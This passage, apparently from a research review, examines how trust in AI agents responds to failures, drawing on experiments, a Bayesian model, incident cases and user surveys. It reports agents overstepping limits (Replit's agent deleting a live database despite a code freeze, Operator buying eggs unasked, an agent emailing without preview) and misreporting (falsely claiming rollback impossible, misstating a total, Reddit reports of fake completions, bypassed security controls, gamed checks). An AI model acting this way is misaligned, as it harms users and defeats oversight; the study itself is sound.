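| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest for the email task, and the difference was significant and large against every other task except the schedule (*r* between 0.57 and 0.64). Students also wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any of the other four tasks (*r* above 0.75). All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking them to confirm, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most of them considered the email itself adequate or good.

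Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without approval. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file to their folder, even though a stray file is easy to delete.

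Pochampally and colleagues conclude that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not simply because the stakes were high. They had classed the submission check as the highest-stakes task, yet it received nearly as much trust as the file search. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, and the student could check the recommendation before submitting. They acknowledge that the comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of stakes from the difference between advising and acting.

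The email task also had the lowest success rating, by 0.6 points, so weaker work may explain part of the lower trust. All students did the tasks in the same order and used a version of one agent that sends emails without a preview. But the emails went to a test account, and real ones might have provoked a stronger reaction.

The loss of trust doesn't seem to have spread to other tasks. The internship comparison received the highest trust rating of any task, and it came immediately after the email if the tasks ran in the order listed. At the end of the session, no student refused to use the agent in future, though nine of the 20 would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. The students seem to have judged which tasks they could safely delegate to this agent rather than whether to trust it in general.

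*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) examined how trust changes after a proactive agent, which starts useful work without a request, goes back to behaving well. Thirty students and professionals, 26 of whom had used agents before, read logs of four simulated weeks and imagined being the user. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

In one log, an agent books review sessions for someone taking a language class. The user has told it to always get her confirmation before adding anything to her calendar. On day 2 it proposes a session, waits for her approval and adds it. On day 4 it adds a session without asking and tells her afterwards. The session is correct and conflicts with nothing, so the agent's only error is ignoring her instruction.

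On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent failed to respect an instruction it had previously respected, and rose by 1.27 points when it respected the instruction again. In weeks where one wrong action came between two correct ones, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71), so their lower trust wasn't a complaint about that action. One of them wrote that after a wrong action "an agent has to consistently behave well for a long time".

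In another part of the study, participants treated an unauthorised action as a much more serious fault than an unnecessary question. They chose between an agent that completed the work but ignored the user's instruction about approval and one that followed the instruction but left small gaps in the work. When the user had asked to approve every action, 68% chose the agent that followed the instruction. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, only 15% did, and the rest chose the agent that completed the work, even though it had asked unnecessarily.

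The participants reacted strongly to these harmless outcomes, but they were reading a script, so they lost no time and had no calendar to repair. The logs also repeated the instruction, which made it more noticeable. Only 30 people took part, and most were students.

### Bias, disappointed expectations or learning

People could lose trust after an error because of a bias, because they expected better, or because they learned something from it. A product team would respond differently to each. If users overreact, the team might try to change their reaction. If users learn correctly from the failures they see, only fewer or more predictable failures will help.

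Negativity bias means that a bad event has more influence than an equally informative good one. When an agent nearly always succeeds, its user learns almost nothing new from another success and a lot from a failure, so a larger reaction to failure isn't enough to show a bias. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work by Yu and colleagues in which system failures affected trust more than successes did, but an unbiased user who learns sensibly from each outcome could show the same pattern.

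The airline study gives better evidence of a bias. Participants who saw both forecasters estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right, but they overestimated the model's. They put it at 6.5 ranks, although it had been only 4.4 in the practice rounds. However, they gave these estimates after choosing whom to bet on, so some may have been justifying their choice.

Participants thought that the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes. This might help explain why people treat a model's errors differently from a person's. If an error reveals a permanent fault in a machine but only a temporary lapse in a person, it makes sense to lose more trust in the machine. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings only for exploration and didn't test whether these beliefs caused the effect.

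Unrealistic expectations were common. In the airline study, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. People who had seen it perform still expected about 15. In the first admissions study, the control group thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. People who had seen only the model's forecasts said 28%, and the true figure, judging by the bonuses it would have earned, was about 18%. Much of the loss of confidence therefore brought expectations closer to the model's actual accuracy, though they remained too high.

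Yet the participants didn't describe themselves as disappointed. In the smaller airline study, people who had seen the model's forecasts rated its performance relative to their expectations at about 3, the midpoint of a scale from "much worse" to "much better". Disappointed expectations are a more convincing explanation for the reactions to agents that took actions. The students expected a chance to review the email, and the user in the calendar log had asked for one. A more accurate agent would disappoint them just as much if it acted without asking.

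It is possible to calculate how strongly a rational user should react. Suppose she knows nothing about an agent at the start and treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. She also assumes that the rate stays constant and that failures are independent. After *N* tasks with *f* failures, her best estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{f+1}{N+2}$$

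If the first *n* tasks all succeed, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). If the next one fails, the estimate becomes 2/(*n* + 3). The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{2/(n+3)}{1/(n+2)} = \frac{2(n+2)}{n+3}$$

which gets closer to 2 as the clean record gets longer.

| Successes before the first failure | Estimate before | Estimate after | Increase | Further successes needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 25.0% | 1.75 times | 6 |
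| 20 | 4.5% | 8.7% | 1.91 times | 21 |
| 100 | 0.98% | 1.94% | 1.98 times | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 2.00 times | 1,001 |

The first failure roughly doubles the estimated failure rate, no matter how many successes came before it. The estimate returns to its earlier level only after a new run of successes one longer than the whole previous run. Slow recovery of trust therefore doesn't by itself show that people hold a grudge.

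The doubling can change what a user does even when both estimates are low. Suppose the shop's clerk should stop checking refunds for water bottles once her estimate of the failure rate is below 1%. After 100 correct refunds in a row, her estimate is 0.98%, so she can stop. If the next refund goes wrong, the estimate rises to 1.94%, and she should check again until another 98 refunds without an error bring it back below 1%. The shop's owner could think she is overreacting to one mistake in 101 refunds.

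Applied to the simulated week, the same rule gives a loss of trust with only partial recovery. After one correct action, the estimated chance that the agent will respect the instruction next time is 67%. It falls to 50% after the misstep and rises only to 60% after another correct action. The trust ratings also ended below their starting point. Only the patterns can be compared, not the sizes of the changes, because a five-point trust scale doesn't measure probability.

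Participants in the betting game could also have good reason to remain cautious. By the end, someone who saw five confident errors would have seen about 34 answers with a confidence above 55%, including those five. Under the formula, the risk of error for such answers is 17%, compared with 3% in the control group. But wins and losses were equal in size, so betting the full 10 cents would still have been most profitable for anyone who expected to be right more than half of the time. Both groups bet less than that, which learning alone doesn't explain.

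How much a failure should matter depends on what the user knew before. Suppose she had reliable figures from 1,000 earlier tasks, 20 of which failed. After another 100 successes, a failure would raise her estimate of the failure rate only from 1.82% to 1.91%. A shop with good records can therefore be right to react much less to one error than a customer who knows only her own few purchases, even though the customer is also reasoning correctly.

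The formula also doesn't account for the order of events, which is a weakness when the model behind a product can change. If a user thinks that last year's record belongs to a different model, she should count only recent tasks. With 20 recent successes, one failure brings her estimate of the failure rate to 8.7%, even if the agent had completed 1,000 earlier tasks.

AI agents are similarly sensitive to one another's errors. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language models could pay to check a teammate's work, and they checked less once the teammate had a good record. A single failure made them check more, and trust returned more slowly than it had formed. Several failures close together did more lasting damage to trust than the same number spread out. A learner might show this pattern if it suspects that the failure rate has changed, but not if it assumes the rate is constant. This makes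 learning a more plausible explanation for people's reactions too, though language models learn from human writing and may be reproducing human habits.

### What short experiments leave out

In the airline study, participants could switch from the model to their own judgement with one click. A person who gives up an agent may have to learn another product, move her files and permissions, or go back to doing the work herself. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article on whether consumers want humans or algorithms to decide, found that preferences depended even more on relative costs and benefits than on relative accuracy, and that people tended to stay with the default option. Someone who trusts her agent less after an error may therefore keep using it for a long time.

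The experiments were also short. The betting game took 6.7 minutes on average, so its "slow recovery" covers only a few minutes of questions. Participants read the four simulated weeks, along with ten other scenarios, in a session that took most of them 40 to 60 minutes. Over months, a user might forget an early failure, learn which requests to avoid or grow careless about checking, but none of these experiments ran long enough to show which of these happens. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks people how likely they were to delegate again after real failures they had experienced, but their answers depend on memory.

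Real users benefit from an agent's past successes in ways that participants in an experiment don't. Right answers in the betting game saved participants no work, and the simulated calendar didn't hold anyone's real appointments. But if an agent has saved a user 40 hours of work and then wastes two, she is still 38 hours ahead. She can reasonably double her estimate of its failure rate and keep delegating to it because it is still worth using.

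None of these experiments tested a rare failure after dozens or hundreds of successes, which is the case that matters most for a good agentic product. The AI in the betting game was wrong on 30% of ordinary questions, and the agent in the simulated week made its mistake at the second rating. The formula predicts that a first failure will about double the estimated failure rate after either 20 or 1,000 successes, but real users may react more strongly than that or barely react.

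These experiments also didn't isolate the effect of inconsistency. The calendar agent comes closest, since it followed the same standing instruction on one day and ignored it on another, but it also made more mistakes than the agent that always complied. To test whether inconsistency itself damages trust, researchers would have to compare two agents with the same accuracy, one that always fails on the same requests and one that fails unpredictably, and let people use each long enough to notice the difference.

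## What deployed products show: incidents, postmortems and usage logs

Companies and their customers use agents for months with real data and money, which short experiments can't reproduce. But the public hears about only a few failures, and companies rarely publish what users did afterwards. The best-documented cases have very different causes, and few were clearly due to chance.

### Replit's deleted database

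Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software companies. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr said the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

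Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing. The agent kept making changes. When its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed the data. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work. This was false, and he recovered the data himself.

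The agent's messages gave panic as the reason for the deletion. That is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates an explanation of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The set-up SaaStr describes explains more. Replit's apps used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, and the agent had permission to delete anything in it. The code freeze existed only as text in the prompt. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data.

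The main fault was therefore a missing permission check. Nondeterminism may also have contributed, but nobody can tell. The repeated breaches of the freeze look more like a persistent weakness than one unlucky output. A rerun might settle the question, but Lemkin hasn't published his exact prompts, as The Stack pointed out. People also dispute whether the database counted as a production system.

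Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit began giving every app separate development and live databases, and restricted the agent to the development one by default. It also improved the restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. Separate databases would have prevented the loss even if the agent had run the same commands. None of these changes makes the agent more consistent, and SaaStr complained that users still couldn't enforce a code freeze.

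Lemkin first asked how anyone could use such a tool in production. SFist (2025) reports that days later he was still using it and praising the improvements. According to SaaStr (2025), by late 2025 he had built more than ten apps with Replit, people had used those apps over 750,000 times, and he called the agent part of his team. In SaaStr (2026) he describes an agent built on Replit that sends his company's marketing campaigns by itself.

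After this severe failure, Lemkin delegated more work to agents, though he also became more careful. He told Fortune that if he had known then how often AI makes false statements, the database would still have been deleted, but he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. In 2026, he advises users to spend 30 days reviewing every output of a new agent before it goes out. He seems to trust agents' accounts of their own work less, while still relying on them to do it. He also calls the July 2025 agent "too immature" and says later versions remember his projects much better. If the product has changed that much, an old failure is weak evidence of how reliable the current version is.

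Lemkin is only one user, and he has business reasons to be positive about Replit. He has given a presentation there, and its executives appeared at his 2026 conference. A customer who lost a database and moved to a competitor would have had less reason to write about it.

### An unrequested carton of eggs

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He ran the test early in 2025 and logged the agent in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It moved on to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer.

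A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a card payment. The agent had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus $18.24 for delivery, fees and a tip, a total of $31.43. It hadn't asked him first, and it reported the total as $19.68.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any purchase. But the company had trained the model to ask, so the safeguard depended on the same model whose mistakes it was supposed to catch. A check in the payment software that blocked unconfirmed purchases would have worked regardless of the model's output. OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and was making the requirements stricter.

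OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published at launch, had already reported that on a set of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. It therefore failed to ask about one time in twelve. If these failures were independent, a user whose tasks included twelve such actions would have a 63% chance that at least one went ahead without her approval. At that rate, an event like the egg purchase was very likely once many people used the product.

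Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI also gave the model 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With so few prompts, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%. Since the model asked for confirmation only 92% of the time, users would have to catch nearly every mistake they were shown for that estimate to hold.

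OpenAI reported new figures for an updated Operator in May (OpenAI, 2025) and for its successor in July (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, OpenAI, 2025).

| Product | Asked when it should have | Asked before financial transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | not reported |
| Operator, May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% |

The overall rate hardly changed. OpenAI says the July figure is an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. Both versions of Operator also scored lower in July's comparison, at 91% and 92%. The 100% for financial transactions is more relevant to the egg purchase, but the May document doesn't give the number of transactions tested. If the 607 tasks were divided evenly among the 20 categories, each would have about 30, and 30 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.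 In a separate trial, Understanding AI found ChatGPT Agent much better than Operator at buying groceries, though it still made mistakes.

Chance may explain why the software let a payment through without asking Fowler to confirm it. OpenAI's word "occasionally" suggests this, but a score of 92% on 607 different tasks would also fit a model that always fails to ask on the same 8% of them. Fowler had allowed the software to add eggs to an order, which may have made his request ambiguous, and OpenAI said it was working on ambiguous situations. Repeating his request many times could have distinguished chance from a consistent failure.

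Fowler was less concerned about the $31 than about what an agent might do with his work email, his thermostat or his car. Like the students whose agent sent an email without a preview, he objected to an action he hadn't approved, but his agent had also made a poor purchase.

### From an incident to a failure rate

Rabanser and colleagues mention these two cases together with a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. They write that all three had seemed capable in internal assessments but "failed unreliably" in deployment. That description doesn't establish whether the chatbot's error was consistent. If it gave the same illegal advice to every business owner who asked, the city would need to correct its sources or block the topic. If its answers varied, two owners with the same question could get opposite advice. The city could find out by asking the same question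 many times in the same words. A confirmation step wouldn't have helped either way, because the chatbot only gave information and the harm would come from owners acting on it.

None of these cases gives a failure rate, because an incident report records a failure without the number of attempts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* describes the egg purchase and names the companies involved and the person harmed, but it doesn't include how many purchases Operator handled correctly. The entry would be the same whether Operator made one unauthorised purchase in 1,000, which would be a serious defect, or one in ten million, which might be tolerable.

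Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem. If people use a product *N* times, it fails at a rate *q*, and a share *r* of the failures becomes public, then

$$\text{public incidents} = N \times q \times r$$

If use grows tenfold while the failure rate halves, incidents rise fivefold even though the product is more reliable. The share that becomes public also depends on who is affected and how good the story is. Fowler, for example, had a newspaper column, and Lemkin had an audience of software founders. Counts of public incidents leave out silent failures and customers who lose $31 and complain to nobody.

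Fowler's column about his week with Operator mentions eight tasks. The agent did three well, including a restaurant booking, completed a fourth after he made it correct a misread price, and failed at the other four. He chose the tasks to test a new product and write about it, so the failure rate of one half wouldn't apply to someone who uses the agent only for restaurant bookings.

A single incident can still prove that a dangerous action is possible. Replit's agent could delete live data because its apps kept development and live data in one database, so other customers faced the same risk, even if they had lost nothing. The company can remove the agent's access to live data without knowing how often such deletions happen. It does need to know the rate of failures that it can't prevent outright, such as misread requests.

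### Three server bugs in the summer of 2025

A company that keeps logs can count failures across all its users. Anthropic did this after people complained in August and early September 2025 that its Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in how the company ran the models.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version that would accept much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common. At its peak on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The error was much rarer for customers who reached the model through other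 companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The same users could be hit repeatedly because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 100 users each send 20 messages and 16% of all messages are misrouted, an average of about three per user. If the system routed each message independently, about 97 users would have at least one misrouted message. With perfectly sticky routing, 16 users would have all 20 messages misrouted and the other 84 would have none.

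The 16 users would reasonably conclude that the product was broken, while the other 84 would not understand their complaints. The real routing was somewhere in between, but it helps explain why public reports conflicted. It also makes the share of failed requests a poor guide to how many people have lost confidence in a product, or how badly it has failed them.

Another bug came from a faulty configuration on some of Anthropic's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. The problem began on 25 August and had ended by 2 September.

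The third bug was in the software that selects the most probable tokens before the random draw. In December 2024, engineers had worked around a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault. The fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could make the bug disappear.

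This bug is the closest of these cases to harmful nondeterminism, although it was caused by a software fault, not sampling. Ordinary rounding differences between batches change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied, but this fault could remove the most likely token even when the model gave it a much higher probability than any other. A refund agent could lose "received" from its list of candidate tokens and count the days from the wrong date, even if it had learned the policy perfectly.

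Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests didn't reveal the problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a bad token. The tests also weren't sensitive enough. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of them failed, a test score would fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, and a test with 100 tasks can easily have a margin of error of 5 points. Finally, a test can detect a routing error only if it goes through the production routing system, and Anthropic didn't run its quality tests there continuously.

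User reports weren't much easier to interpret. Each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Negative reports increased sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the poor answers looked at first like normal variation in performance.

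Anthropic corrected the routing and replaced the approximate method with a slightly less efficient exact one. It also developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. These tests should help it detect similar faults sooner, but the company acknowledged that it still needs reports from users.

The incident also affected trust in the company. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately serving a worse model, and the company replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its first explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded in *Anthropic status* on 9 September, referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was fair for most of August, but it didn't show that almost a third of Claude Code users had received at least one misrouted answer. After the full postmortem,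 Willison wrote in *Anthropic* that he welcomed the detail but that the company's reputation for serving models reliably had "taken a notable hit". This is one experienced observer's judgement and doesn't show how many customers agreed.

### Three product changes in the spring of 2026

In its April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic again found three overlapping causes, this time in the program around the model. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

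| Change | In effect | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because at the high setting the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave only slightly worse results with much less waiting. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed it.

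Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the prompt so that later steps can use it. To save money, engineers meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier changes.

The instruction about shorter messages limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, found that scores on one of them fell by 3%, and removed the instruction. Drops of this size are hard to detect. If a success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a tester needs about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

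Each of these faults followed from a specific change, not from chance, and the deletion bug appeared whenever a session met its conditions. But the faults began and ended on different dates and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like what Anthropic called "broad, inconsistent degradation". A programmer whose agent became forgetful after lunch might well have blamed bad luck, when the cause was leaving the session idle for an hour. So complaints that an agent has become inconsistent are weak evidence of nondeterminism.

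Anthropic began investigating in early March but struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for staff to notice. After it reached users, engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The repeated-run benchmarks described earlier would probably have missed it too, because their runs don't include an hour's break.

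More of Anthropic's staff now have to use exactly the same version of Claude Code as customers. The company also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality. It reset all subscribers' usage limits. The postmortem explains the failures well but, unlike the 2025 one, doesn't give the share of users affected, so readers can't tell how common the failures were.

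It does include one observation about behaviour. Anthropic first responded to complaints about the medium setting by adding notices and an easier way to select a higher one, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have been satisfied, and others may not have noticed the option or linked it to the poorer answers. Continued use of a setting or a product is therefore a poor measure of trust.

### What usage figures reveal about trust

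If failures drove most users away, products with well-known problems should shrink, but Claude Code doesn't seem to have done so. In an article about the complaints of spring 2026, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, more than three times the figure at the end of 2025, and that Claude Code had contributed much of the company's success. However, total revenue doesn't measure how affected customers reacted. New customers can easily outnumber those who leave, and many existing customers may have stayed because switching tools would have been more trouble than a few bad weeks.

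By contrast, The Information reports that ChatGPT Agent fell from four million weekly users around its launch in July 2025, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users, to fewer than one million a few months later. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

Early failures could have caused ChatGPT Agent's reported loss of three quarters of its users by destroying trust, but other explanations are at least as good. The Information's source said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites problems with speed, reliability and security. Many people also try a new feature once out of curiosity. Neither article compares users who had seen the agent fail with users who hadn't, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed to the decline.

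Interest in OpenAI's agents later recovered. In July 2026, its coding agent Codex and a new office agent, ChatGPT Work, had more than 10 million weekly users between them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Codex alone had grown from 5 million at the end of May to about 8 million by mid-July. OpenAI had just released its GPT-5.6 model and had repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage people to use the products more. The 10 million may include few of the people who had abandoned ChatGPT Agent. As The Next Web points out, a weekly total also doesn't show how often people return once the novelty fades.

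Measuring the effect of failures requires records of individual users, and even these can be misleading. People who give an agent more tasks are more likely to see it fail, and also more likely to still be using the product a month later. Simply comparing users who have seen failures with those who haven't could therefore make it look as if failures increase loyalty.

Anthropic's routing error offers a way around this problem. If the misrouting was unrelated to what users asked for, it was close to a randomized experiment. Among users who sent the same number of messages on the same days, the company could compare what share of misrouted and correctly routed users were still using Claude Code a month later. Sticky routing would make the contrast sharper, because some users got many poor answers in a row while similar users got none. The company could also use its logs to check whether affected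 users gave the agent smaller tasks or interrupted it more often.

The postmortem includes no such comparison. If Anthropic made one and found no difference, it would also need to check whether users had noticed the poorer answers, since they can't lose trust over a failure they never noticed. It could do this by comparing how often each group submitted complaints.

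## What users and developers report in interviews, surveys and forums

A company's logs can show that a user stopped delegating after a failure, but not whether she noticed the failure or what she thought of it. Researchers have to ask users or read what they write to each other to find that out. Most of the people they reach still use AI, so the results usually leave out people who quit using it after a bad failure.

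### The most common concern

In one week of December 2025, 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries gave interviews about what they want from AI and what worries them. Anthropic described the study in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. A version of Claude asked everyone a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic had tested this interviewer on 1,250 professionals. Claude also sorted the transcripts into categories, which a small team of researchers then analysed.

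When the interviewer asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they hoped for, 81% said yes. When asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values, 26.7% raised unreliability, more than any other concern. Jobs and the economy came next at 22.3%, then the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. But people named 2.3 concerns on average, and for many of them unreliability was not the main one. Worry about jobs predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than any other concern, so unreliability may not be the concern that matters most.

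Unreliability stood out more when people talked about decisions. Anthropic also counted everyone who discussed particular benefits and harms anywhere in the interview. It found that 22% said AI helps with decision-making, while 37% said its unreliability gets in the way. Of the five pairs of benefits and harms that Anthropic compared, this was the only one in which more people raised the harm than the benefit. Most spoke from experience, including 79% of those who described the harm. Nearly half of all lawyers had run into unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. Many people evidently keep consulting AI after it has given them bad advice.

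Checking AI output uses up some of the time that AI saves. Half of the participants mentioned saving time, but 18% said these gains could be illusory, for example because they had to verify the output. One American complained of a permanent "fact-check tax".

The participants chose to take part, and all were active users who had found AI useful enough to keep using it, so the margin of error for a random sample of this size, about 0.3 percentage points, doesn't apply. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have made the answers more positive. The questions covered AI in general, and the unreliability category includes invented facts and false citations as well as failed tasks, so the results can't show whether people mind an inconsistent AI more than one that is consistently wrong.

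### Complaints about agents on Reddit

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Shravika Mittal and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Microsoft study complaints about agents in particular. They collected 163,487 posts written by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way that the user didn't expect. Falsely reporting that a job is finished counts as a delegation failure, but merely failing to solve a coding problem doesn't, nor does a server outage.

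To build a list of categories, the lead author read posts from each community until she had found 15 failures in each, 120 in all. The team then had a language model, GPT-5.1, search samples of up to a tenth of the posts for kinds of failure missing from the list. This added six categories, for a total of 23. GPT-5.1 then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts independently and found that about 95% of the model's labels were right but that it had missed about a third of the failures.

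| Group | Share of failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), using far more resources than the task needs (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed plan (11.5%), planning unnecessary work (1.8%), keeping to an outdated plan (0.5%) |
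| False accounts | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%), misstating what exists (3.2%), misstating which tools it has (3.1%), misrepresenting a source (0.8%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%), taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%), bypassing a security control (1.3%), asking unnecessarily (1.2%), exceeding its role (0.8%), misusing sub-agents (0.6%) |
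| Manner | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%), giving in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattery or excessive apology (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing data to people or tools that shouldn't have it |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Passing a check without doing what the user wanted |

Posts that describe a failure make up 2.7% of the collection, but this isn't a failure rate, because users rarely post about tasks that went well.

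None of the 23 categories describes an agent that handles the same request differently at different times. This is only weak evidence that users don't care about inconsistency. Most people don't repeat a request often enough to notice it, and those who notice may report only that the agent ignored an instruction. The study also left out plain failures to solve a problem, where a successful second attempt would make inconsistency most obvious.

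Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks, which offer more opportunities to waste time and money. If so, the number of failures users see may fall more slowly than the failure rate on any given task.

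### Severe failures are harder to notice

Mittal and colleagues then studied 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read five scenarios of about 150 words, adapted from Reddit posts, each describing a different one of the 23 kinds of failure. Participants said whether they had experienced each kind of failure and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again afterwards.

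Before seeing any scenarios, participants were asked to describe a failure from memory. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, participants between them recognised every category from their own experience. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about flattery or excessive apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it from memory. How common a failure was on Reddit barely correlated with how many participants had experienced it (correlation 0.03). The shares in the table therefore reflect what people choose to write about, and a survey that asks users to list their agent's failures will miss many of them.

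Participants rated bypassing a security control (4.24) and exposing information (4.14) as the most serious failures. Misstating which tools the agent has (1.83) and asking for unnecessary permission (1.93) were among the mildest. Across the 23 categories, participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). They rated false reports of completed work and consequential steps taken without permission as both serious and hard to notice.

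The participants were judging scenarios, and nobody tested what they would actually notice. They may have rated some failures as serious because those failures would be hard to notice. But if the pattern holds in practice, users will underestimate the share of their agents' failures that are severe. Suppose an agent has ten harmless failures and three severe ones, and its user notices nine of the harmless ones but only one of the severe. She would conclude that one failure in ten is severe, when the true share is nearly one in four. She would then trust the agent too much, because she missed two of the three severe failures.

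### People who have experienced a failure mind it less

Mittal and colleagues found that participants who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than those who hadn't. This is the opposite of what we would expect if failures weigh heavily in trust. Compared with participants who thought the failure plausible but hadn't experienced it, they rated it 0.60 points less severe, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher. The differences from participants who considered the failure implausible were larger, at 0.84 and 0.98 points.

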